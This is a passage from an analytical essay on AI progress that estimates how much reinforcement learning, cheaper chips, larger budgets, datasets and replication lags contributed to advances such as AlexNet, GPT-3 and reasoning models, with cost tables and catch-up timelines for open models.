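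*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model. A curriculum moves from easier problems to harder ones, so the model may be able to solve some of the hard problems by the time it reaches them. This could make groups in which every solution is wrong less common.

The two sides mostly tested different things. Yue's group looked at fairly short training on mathematics and code, which are common in base models' training data. Liu's group found its clearest new abilities after long training on puzzles that were probably rare in the base model's data. Also, no number of failed attempts can prove that an ability is absent, because a model that succeeds once in a million tries will look the same as one that never succeeds.

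For the first reasoning models, the evidence favours the view that training mainly drew out existing ability. The practical gain was still large, because a user with no answer key can't tell which of 256 solutions is right and is much better served by a model that solves the problem on the first attempt. In the table above, the trained model's first attempts succeeded less than half as often as the base model did with 256 attempts, so training also left most of the stock unused.

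### How large was the jump?

AIME exaggerates the jump, because competition mathematics is unusually easy to check. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Fitting this to all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

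The best models' capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling the team had set as its threshold for an acceleration. The method also gave false alarms an average of 38 percent of the time on simulated data with no acceleration.

The break comes five months before o1-preview. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started it, but the date may be imprecise. If capability jumped in the autumn, fitting two straight lines could place the bend too early, because an earlier bend would bring the fit closer to the later points. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

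The same index gives a rough size for the jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and o1 scored 2.28 that December. At the rate before the break, the index would have risen by only about 0.16 in that time, so o1 was about 0.9 years ahead of that trend. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been slower than the trend, and at that slower rate o1 was about 2.4 years ahead.

OpenAI improved GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, mainly through more pretraining. It scored 2.09, below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small reasoning model released five months earlier. At that point, reinforcement learning seems to have been the better use of money.

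### The forecast of a plateau

If reasoning models used up a one-off stock, progress should slow once it runs out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make a forecast of this kind. They use time horizons from the research organisation METR, which measure how long a task takes a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. Their formula multiplies two kinds of progress:

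time horizon = *a* × base ability × (1 + *b* × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-shaped curve over time, and reasoning ability counts only for models trained to reason. The fitted curve for base ability reaches its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning reaches its midpoint in June 2026. Growth in each ability slows after the midpoint and approaches a plateau.

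The plateau follows from the choice of curve, since every S-shaped curve eventually levels off. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast. They fitted it to only 15 AI models and had no later data to test it on.

Later results have ruled out their simpler model, a single S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025. The best models then had time horizons of roughly two hours or less, and the midpoint of an S-curve is half its ceiling, so the ceiling would be about four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

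The two-curve version is harder to judge, because its forecast separates from METR's exponential trend only in July 2026, and the two months since then are too short to test it. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled form of Ho's index, on which a plateau in time horizons should also appear as a slowdown. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives o1 142.3 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest model 167. Scores rose by about 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 16 a year from GPT-5 to the newest model, so there was no slowdown by early September 2026.

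### Buying more reinforcement learning

Developers had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, so continued growth did not necessarily come from the original stock. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 H800 hours of reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, at a cost of $530,000. That is two and a half times R1-Zero's total. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining.

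The largest companies publish less. OpenAI said that o3, released in April 2025, was trained to reason with about ten times as much compute as o1. That July, xAI described the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as being on the scale of pretraining. On Ho's index, o3 and Grok 4 both scored 2.51, 0.23 above o1. New data and better methods probably contributed too, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gain came from the extra compute.

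The first step from a pretrained model to a reasoning model seems to add little to the cost of pretraining, while later steps seem to require increasing amounts of new spending. DeepSeek's R1 improved little on V3 in software engineering, scoring 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified compared with V3's 42.0 percent. DeepSeek explained that checking each attempt took too long for large-scale reinforcement learning. Further gains from pretrained models in software engineering required spending on suitable tasks and on machines to run their tests.

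## Larger budgets or cheaper resources: what paid for the compute

GPT-3 used hundreds of thousands of times as much training compute as AlexNet. Cheaper chips or bigger budgets could explain such an increase. Two projects from 2012 and 2013 clearly show the difference between cheaper chips and bigger budgets, because they trained nearly the same network on very different hardware.

### Google's thousand machines and Stanford's three

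In 2012 a team at Google trained a network with more than a billion parameters on unlabelled pictures from YouTube. Some of its units learned to respond to human faces, and others to cats. The team used DistBelief, which *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes as software for training one large network across thousands of ordinary computers.

Andrew Ng, who had worked on the Google project, then helped repeat it at Stanford with graphics cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes the Stanford system, in which each server held four Nvidia GTX 680 cards. The hardware costs below come from The Register (2013), and the Stanford figure is presumably for the three-machine version.

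| | Google | Stanford | Stanford, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Parameters | over 1 billion | over 1 billion | 11 billion |
| Training time | a few days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Hardware cost | about $1 million | about $20,000 | |

Stanford did much the same job for about a fiftieth of the money. Nvidia's gaming cards had been programmable since 2007, so they were a hardware overhang for anyone still using ordinary processors in 2012, worth a factor of about 50 at these prices.

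Coates's first program ran at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. The team then changed the network so that whole blocks of neurons took input from the same patch of the image. This let the card do a few large multiplications instead of many scattered small ones, and raised its speed on the main calculations to between 700 and 890 billion operations per second.

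Slow connections between machines were another obstacle. Sending a gigabyte of parameters over ordinary office cabling would have taken at least eight seconds, while a graphics card needed only milliseconds to process a picture, so the team bought InfiniBand, a much faster type of connection.

Cheap computing power also didn't improve the results by itself. When a Stanford network grew from 1.8 billion to 11 billion parameters, the accuracy of its best unit fell from 88.2 to 86.5 percent at telling faces from other pictures, and from 73.0 to 69.4 percent for cats. Coates and colleagues concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and a good set of labels, had more effect on the field.

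### Splitting the growth into parts

The same comparison can be made for any two training runs:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × change in utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Coates's rewritten program more than doubled it. Spending here means the value of the chip time used, so running the same chips for twice as long counts as twice the spending.

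Only the price-performance part can be a hardware overhang in the strict sense, and only if it built up before the advance without AI developers using it. A laboratory that replaces its chips with every better generation increases its training compute as price-performance improves, but never builds up an unused stock. Gamers paid for most of the improvement in graphics cards before 2012, so the potential gain for AI grew each year at no cost to AI researchers, whereas a larger training budget has to come from someone who wants the model.

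### Training compute since 1952

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. OpenAI attributed part of the faster growth to chips that did more operations per dollar, but thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

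At first, money alone could not have produced this growth in compute. Most of the results OpenAI listed from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, because few groups had the software to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, with diminishing returns from each additional chip. Later methods, including the kind of self-play used for AlphaGo Zero, could use many more chips at once. In 2013, a company would probably have had trouble spending GPT-3's budget on a single network.

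In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 notable models, far more than OpenAI had, and found slower growth after 2012 than OpenAI did. They divided the history into three periods. Before about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months. It then doubled about every 6 months. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a separate group of large-scale models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, and the compute used by this group doubled about every 10 months.

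Sevilla and colleagues suggest that large companies' budgets let them break away from the earlier trend. They are not confident that the large models form a separate group, and they had only 16 to measure. An earlier analysis they cite found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years before, so growth had nearly stopped for the very largest runs.

The record changes slope around 2010 or 2012 but has no obvious jump. One might expect a jump if researchers had suddenly begun using years of idle hardware. Its absence is only weak evidence against an overhang, because just 19 of the models date from before 2010 and researchers moved to GPUs over several years. Extending the pre-2010 trend to late 2012 gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, but AlexNet used several hundred times that.

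### Prices and training costs up to 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* estimates that operations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years for GPUs in general, every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs available at each date. In more recent Epoch AI figures, which weight each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

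*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of costs. It covers 41 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Hardware loses value as better chips appear, so the study defines cost as the value the hardware lost during the training run plus the cost of electricity. This cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

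The table converts all these trends to yearly growth.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, notable models | 1952–2010 | 1.5× |
| Compute, notable models except the largest | 2010–2022 | 4.3× |
| Compute, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× |
| Compute, leading language models | since 2020 | 5× |
| Price-performance, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 1.3× |
| Price-performance, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.5× |
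| Training cost, largest models | 2016–2023 | 2.4× |

Before 2010, compute grew about as fast as chips improved, so the typical project can't have spent much more than its predecessors. Since then, compute has grown much faster than price-performance, and most of the difference must come from higher spending.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Even if price-performance had improved by 49 percent a year throughout, cheaper chips would account for only about a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 1,000 would have to come from higher spending and better utilisation. Utilisation can't have contributed much, because a chip already running at a quarter of its top speed has at most a factor of 4 left to gain.

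Buying the hardware costs far more than the value it loses in one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, from March 2023, cost $40 million by their main measure, but that the chips and other equipment cost $800 million to acquire. A company can use the equipment for other work afterwards, but it has to pay for it up front. Research staff are also a large expense, and their salaries and shares made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost of the four models for which the team estimated it.

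If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4 onward, it would be about $860 million in September 2026 and would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027. Total spending on computing has certainly kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include experiments and running models for customers as well as training.

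### From AlexNet to GPT-3

Published costs often use different methods, so comparing them directly can be badly misleading. The calculation here follows Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which applies one formula to every model:

hardware cost = training compute / (price-performance × utilisation × working life of the chips)

The calculation assumes that chips last two years and run at 35 percent of their top speed. Either assumption could be wrong for a particular model, but the error cancels out in a ratio of two models if it is off by the same factor for both. Price-performance follows the trend for all GPUs, which rises tenfold every 8.17 years.

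1. Training compute. GPT-3 used 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and one AlexNet network about 4.1 × 10¹⁷, so the ratio is about 770,000.
2. Cheaper chips. The ImageNet contest of September 2012 and GPT-3's release in May 2020 were 7.67 years apart. Over that time, price-performance rose by a factor of 10^(7.67/8.17), or about 8.7.
3. Utilisation. The formula uses 35 percent for both, which gives a factor of 1. OpenAI assumed 33 percent for AlexNet, and another published estimate uses 25 percent for GPT-3, so the true factor is probably not far from 1.
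4. Spending. This has to supply the rest, 770,000 / 8.7, or about 89,000.

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-3 by this method is $700,000. Dividing by 89,000 gives about $8 for AlexNet. If Krizhevsky's two cards cost $500 each and lasted two years, five and a half days of training used up about $7.50 of their value, which is close to that estimate.

Compute grew by 5.9 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cheaper chips accounted for 0.9 of these and larger budgets for 4.9, so chips contributed about 16 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

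The split between larger budgets and cheaper hardware depends somewhat on which chips are used for the estimate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, data-centre chips for which Nvidia charged a large premium. Using their estimated price, Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-3 at $1.1 million, which would mean that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of only about 5 to the growth in compute. Using the faster trend for GPUs in AI research, that factor would be about 13. In both cases, spending rose by a factor of at least tens of thousands.

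Mixing methods of estimating cost causes a much worse error. A widely quoted estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 uses the hourly rental price of V100s. Comparing it with $7.50 for AlexNet implies that spending rose about 610,000-fold and that eight years of progress in chips contributed almost nothing to the growth in compute.

Little of the 8.7-fold improvement was an overhang in the strict sense. AI researchers were already using GPUs in 2012 and bought better ones as they came out. The Transformer appeared in June 2017, and at the trend rate, price-performance improved only about 2.3-fold between then and GPT-3. Training the same model in 2017 would therefore have cost a little over twice as much.

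AlexNet was different, although its low cost complicates the accounting. Epoch AI's trend line for notable models begins in June 2009 at two cents of hardware per training run. By the formula, spending rose 400-fold from two cents to $8. But nobody had to approve a bigger budget, since a researcher only had to leave a computer running for a week. At this scale, "spending" can mean using idle time on machines people already own, which fits the definition of a hardware overhang quite well.

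### AlphaGo and Stable Diffusion on the same scale

By the same method, Epoch AI estimates $1.5 million for AlphaGo Zero. Stable Diffusion's training used 150,000 chip-hours on A100s, each with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At 35 percent of that speed, training took about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP.

| Model | Date | Compute (AlexNet = 1) | Factor from cheaper chips | Factor from spending | Hardware cost |
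|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 800,000 | 4.2 | 190,000 | $1.5 million |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 770,000 | 8.7 | 89,000 | $700,000 |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | 145,000 | 16 | 8,900 | $70,000 |

Each of these costs covers one final training run and excludes staff, failed attempts and preparatory experiments. The costs are also lower than rental prices, which is why Stable Diffusion comes to $70,000 here but several hundred thousand dollars at commercial hourly rates.

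The figures in AlphaGo Zero's row are the least certain. Epoch AI's cost estimate implies about as much compute as GPT-3 used, while OpenAI's earlier estimate was around half that. The true cost was probably much higher than $1.5 million, because the self-play games ran on Google's own chips. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told *Wired* in 2017 that the training hardware had cost as much as $35 million. Epoch AI's report suggests that at least half of this might fairly count towards AlphaGo Zero.

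The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 was much cheaper to train. Training its networks took 1,450 GPU-days, which is about the working life of two GPUs if each lasts two years. Even at $5,000 per GPU, that comes to only $10,000, not counting the self-play games. Most of the growth in DeepMind's spending on Go therefore seems to have come after the program could beat a professional.

Stable Diffusion is the only one of the three later models that cost less than a typical researcher's yearly salary. Cheaper chips and compressing the pictures before training both helped lower the cost. Even so, two gaming cards like AlexNet's, running at 35 percent utilisation, would have needed well over a thousand years to train it.

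### Can unspent money be an overhang?

The strict definition leaves out an important fact about GPT-3, which is that the money for a model of its size had been available for years. DeepMind spent at least as much on AlphaGo Zero in 2017. In 2016, Google trained its translation system for about $300,000, compared with $1.1 million for GPT-3, according to Epoch AI's estimates from actual chip prices. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that companies could spend much more, since the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware and the largest training runs used equipment worth a few million. It added that companies could also train models on some of the many chips they already used to run finished ones.

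Someone could reasonably call this money an unused stock, because it was available, nobody was spending it on large language models, and results improved abruptly once OpenAI had a reason to do so. Gwern Branwen has made a similar argument about research budgets. For someone trying to predict a sudden advance, it may not matter much whether a laboratory finds idle chips or gets approval for a larger budget.

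But by that standard almost any investment would count as an overhang. Investors could usually have paid for a railway or a drug trial some years before they did, and no one would call that an overhang. Also, unlike a gaming card at night, money that a company does not spend on AI is rarely idle. It pays for other projects or earns a return, which the company gives up if it moves the money to AI.

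A stock of unused chips becomes more useful each year because other customers keep paying for better ones, and once someone finds the method, others can use it cheaply. A budget does not grow just because AI researchers leave it unspent, and everyone who adopts the method has to pay again. A one-off stock of money should also run out, but training costs grew 2.4-fold a year for eight years in the data of Cottier and colleagues, which looks more like continuing investment than the spending of accumulated funds. Anthropic could hardly have spent $10 billion a quarter on computing in 2023, however much its managers believed in scale.

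GPT-3 comes closest to a real overhang of money, because its training run cost little compared with what large technology companies already spent, and the main obstacle was doubt about whether it would work. For GPT-4, OpenAI and its backers needed equipment worth about $800 million, most of which someone had to decide to buy. For sums of that size, "willingness to spend" includes raising the money and building the data centres as well as changing people's minds.

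## How quickly others caught up, 2013 to 2026

The time others took to replicate a result can be used to test the overhang model without estimating the earlier trend, which is often the least reliable figure in these cases. If the method costs little to use and the accumulated compute and data are available to anyone, both small and large groups should match the result within months.

### Nine cases compared

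The table gives times in whole months from the first public announcement. A comparable result is the first clear case of an outside group roughly matching the original system on the same test or, if the two systems were never given the same test, doing the same job. An open release is a comparable system whose parameters outsiders could download.

| Advance | Announced | First comparable result | Months | First open release | Months |
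|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | DeCAF (Berkeley), October 2013 | 12 | DeCAF | 12 |
| AlphaGo | January 2016 | Fine Art (Tencent), March 2017 | 13 | ELF OpenGo (Facebook), May 2018 | 27 |
| Google's neural translation | September 2016 | Microsoft, November 2016 | 1 | Edinburgh's WMT system, 2016 | Already out |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6 | ELF OpenGo | 6 |
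| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Students at Brown University, August 2019 | 6 | The students' model | 6 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs), August 2021 | 14 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022, on request | 23 |
| Codex | July 2021 | CodeGen (Salesforce), March 2022 | 8 | CodeGen | 8 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | Imagen (Google), May 2022 | 1 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite preview, November 2024 | 2 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 |

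AlexNet's method spread quickly. Russakovsky and colleagues report that most of the 24 teams in the 2013 ImageNet contest used deep convolutional networks, and almost all of the 36 teams did in 2014. The winning error rate fell from 16.4 percent in 2012 to 11.7 percent in 2013 and 6.7 percent in 2014. Andrew Howard, who entered in 2013 as an independent consultant, got 13.6 percent. The contest took place only once a year, so some of these teams had probably matched AlexNet months before they could show it.

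The one-month lags are too short to be the result of copying. Seven weeks was hardly enough time for Microsoft to build a translation service after Google announced its own, or for Google to build Imagen after DALL-E 2. These companies were already working on similar systems from the same published research, so a short lag in such cases shows only that rivals were close behind.

The programs that followed AlphaGo Zero show how the computation needed to copy an advance can fall. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks, and the program won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. Volunteers trained Leela Zero by running self-play games on their own computers. In early 2019 David Wu's KataGo overtook the final version of ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Copying AlphaGo Zero quickly had required a lot of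 computation, but better methods had removed most of that requirement 16 months after DeepMind's announcement.

Two students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. They had to collect their own version of WebText and used about $50,000 of cloud computing donated by Google. Salesforce's CodeGen, trained on public code and text, solved 29.3 percent of the HumanEval problems with one attempt, compared with 28.8 percent for Codex. GPT-3 took much longer to match, although OpenAI had published the model's design and most of its training text came from the public web.

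### The followers of GPT-3

Ben Cottier, who later led the study of training costs, investigated this delay for Rethink Priorities in 2022. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, presents case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text from left to right, uses all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. A wider survey found 12 such models besides GPT-3 by September 2022.

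The table lists the best-known followers, including two that were probably weaker than GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | Probably weaker, with about a sixth of the training compute |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | Possibly as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | Similar |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | Better |
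| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | Weaker |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | About 2 percent worse |

DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, a year before it published the model, so the fastest follower took seven months from GPT-3's publication. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put Gopher 14 months behind when measured from the end of training. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed its paper by about four months and DeepMind by about nine, partly to limit access to powerful models.

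Meta and EleutherAI were the only groups Cottier knew of that had set out to replicate GPT-3 itself. He counted a replication as successful if a group trained the same design from scratch and came within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks. Meta's OPT-175B narrowly met this standard on 14 benchmarks. Cottier later wrote that if he started the project again, he probably would not count it as a success.

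### What slowed them down and what helped

Computing power was the biggest obstacle to copying GPT-3. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90 percent range of $5 million to $33 million, and that OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million. Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimates were $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Newer chips account for much of the difference. Waiting two years made a copy much cheaper, but a group still needed millions of dollars.

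Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for a typical project of this kind costs 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the text. Both ratios are very uncertain, ranging from single figures to over 80. Even so, the low cost of the text supports the view that any serious competitor could get web text. Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with universities or a government.

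The second obstacle was the need for experienced engineers. A run of this size can fail in ways that smaller runs do not, and a good team wastes less computing power. Cottier thought that a group with $2 million for computing would need the skills and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories, but that with $10 million, about four people with two years' combined experience of billion-parameter models could probably do it.

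Some groups got their computing power from sponsors. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, lent EleutherAI its GPUs for free because it wanted to test them and learn what training a large model required. EleutherAI used them to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which took less than a third of GPT-3's training compute. French research agencies gave about €3 million of computing to BigScience, an international collaboration that in 2022 released its BLOOM model for anyone to download.

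Published training details also helped, though probably less than money did. EleutherAI copied many of GPT-3's training settings from OpenAI's paper, which Cottier estimates saved it about a month. He thinks the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta, which had a larger staff, by about two weeks. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a free program for spreading one model over many GPUs, later provided much of the missing code, and Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used it.

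Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and text, but Rethink Priorities concludes that they lacked knowledge of how useful models like GPT-3 would be and how predictable the gains from scale were. DeepMind had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, but one of its researchers told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the work "an organizational push". A former Google engineer said Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI, but building such models might not have been a priority.

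The ranking of these factors is a judgement. Cottier interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, but he studied one kind of model over two years and warns that many of his conclusions rely on intuition. His finding about who built the models is firmer because it depends only on a list of developers, although that list could miss models that a company or government kept secret.

### How far open models trail closed ones

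Since 2023, developers have released enough open models to measure the lag continuously. Epoch AI compares each day's best open model with earlier record holders on its capabilities index. The lag is the time since the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better. From January to late May 2026, open models were four months behind on average, or six months if catching up requires a higher score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

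The lag has not shrunk on this measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025. In a separate comparison, it finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open developers are catching up faster. They tested models from three periods on separate sets of benchmarks and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. That time roughly halved from one period to the next. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

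R1's original version, released four months after o1-preview, was still 12 points behind it on the combined score. It counts as a match in the table of nine cases because it did better than o1-preview on AIME. The definition of "comparable" can therefore double the measured lag. The claim that the time halves in each period relies on only three periods and on benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose.

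Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, because developers can train for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Open models lag somewhat further behind on tests of hacking ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best open model 4 to 7 months behind in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts a newer model 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026.

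These short lags are surprising given how little some followers spend. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open models, combined. One reason they can keep up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

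How quickly others catch up is weaker evidence about the original advance when they use distillation. A follower that learns from a finished model uses something the leader paid to create, which did not exist before the advance. So a four-month lag in 2026 does not show that the leader had used idle chips or data.

### News, published methods and staff

A breakthrough can also speed up imitation, because other laboratories put more effort into a problem once they know it has a solution. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. If the effect is strong, others might catch up quickly even when the first group needed no existing stock of compute or data.

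AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best case for separating the effect of news from that of a published method. DeepMind showed its results at a contest in late 2020 but described the design only in outline until July 2021. On the day the full description appeared, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which it had built from the news and that outline within seven months of the contest. RoseTTAFold scored 80 on the contest's proteins, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The team had used 64 GPUs for four weeks, perhaps half of AlphaFold 2's training compute.

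The team could also use a public database where biologists had been depositing protein structures since the 1970s. News of the first success explains why the team started when it did, and the database helps explain how a small group could finish so quickly. A demonstration effect is thus compatible with an overhang, because if all that others lack is the belief that the problem can be solved, the first success gives it to all of them at once.

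Reasoning models are a similar case, since DeepSeek matched o1 within months even though no account of o1's training had been published. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic matched it only about two weeks after its announcement. Earlier papers had described the basic idea, so o1 may have helped its rivals mainly by showing that the method worked at scale. Once DeepSeek had published its own method and model, it became impossible to tell how much other developers gained from the news that such models worked and how much from published methods. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), says several Chinese companies started building such models only after DeepSeek's success and came close to the best open ones within about six months.

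According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. This suggests that knowing a result is possible doesn't tell them most of what they need to know.

Staff who change employers can carry unpublished knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and several of GPT-3's developers left to found Anthropic. But hiring can't explain how AlexNet's method spread to most ImageNet entrants, since only three people had built it. Krizhevsky's paper and code explain the spread much better.

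Slow copying can also have more than one cause. DeepMind finished Gopher within seven months of GPT-3, but Google, which belonged to the same parent company, did not announce PaLM until April 2022. Google probably didn't lack the money, text or skill, so its delay more likely came from other priorities or from the doubts about scale that were common before GPT-3.

EleutherAI's slower progress can't be explained by doubt about large language models. Its members believed in them enough to build them in their spare time, and they had the published method and a public supply of text. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, first told Cottier that they probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs, though he later put the chance at only 40 to 50 percent. AlexNet and GPT-3 were both widely known, but an independent consultant could improve on AlexNet's result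 within about a year, while a capable volunteer group could not match GPT-3 in nearly two.

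## How much earlier each advance could have come

A counterfactual date is the earliest date at which existing resources would have allowed an advance. It depends on what people had before anyone knew the method worked, whereas how quickly others copy a result depends on what they have once they know. Researchers given the complete method could have built some of these systems at least ten years earlier, but finding the method took experiments that also needed hardware.

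### How long algorithms and datasets had waited

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross dated the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six well-known advances.

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
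| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet labels ImageNet photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program for Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Because the advances came so soon after the datasets, he suggests that a lack of good data held AI back more than a lack of algorithms. If so, someone who had assembled ImageNet in the 1990s might have built something like AlexNet soon afterwards.

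But he counts the years differently in the two columns. For algorithms he starts from the first version, although every system except Deep Blue used a later variant. For data he often starts from the latest version. Watson's documents were last updated a year before its win, but Wikipedia, one of the sources, was already ten years old. Google gathered its text in the same year as its translation result, so the lag of zero shows only that the team collected the text when it needed it.

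The choice of starting point can reverse the result. Google's neural translation system of 2016 came 19 years after the first papers on the idea and two years after attention was introduced. Its data lag is almost thirty years counting from the first use of the Canadian Hansards, but close to zero counting from Google's latest collection.

Researchers made some of these datasets for AI, including ImageNet and the Arcade Learning Environment, the software that let DeepMind's program play decades-old Atari games. People tend to build such things when they think a problem is ready for progress, so a short lag between a dataset and an advance may reflect growing interest in the problem rather than the effect of the data.

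Deep Blue is a doubtful example for another reason. Its dataset was a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, but the roboticist Hans Moravec attributes most of the progress in computer chess to speed. Deep Blue had 256 special chips and examined 200 million positions a second (Moravec, 1998, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*).

Later cases don't follow the pattern. Codex appeared 13 years after GitHub opened but only four years after the Transformer, and GPT-3 appeared 13 years after Common Crawl was founded but only three years after the Transformer. The list also contains only successes, so it excludes any dataset that existed for twenty years without leading to an advance.

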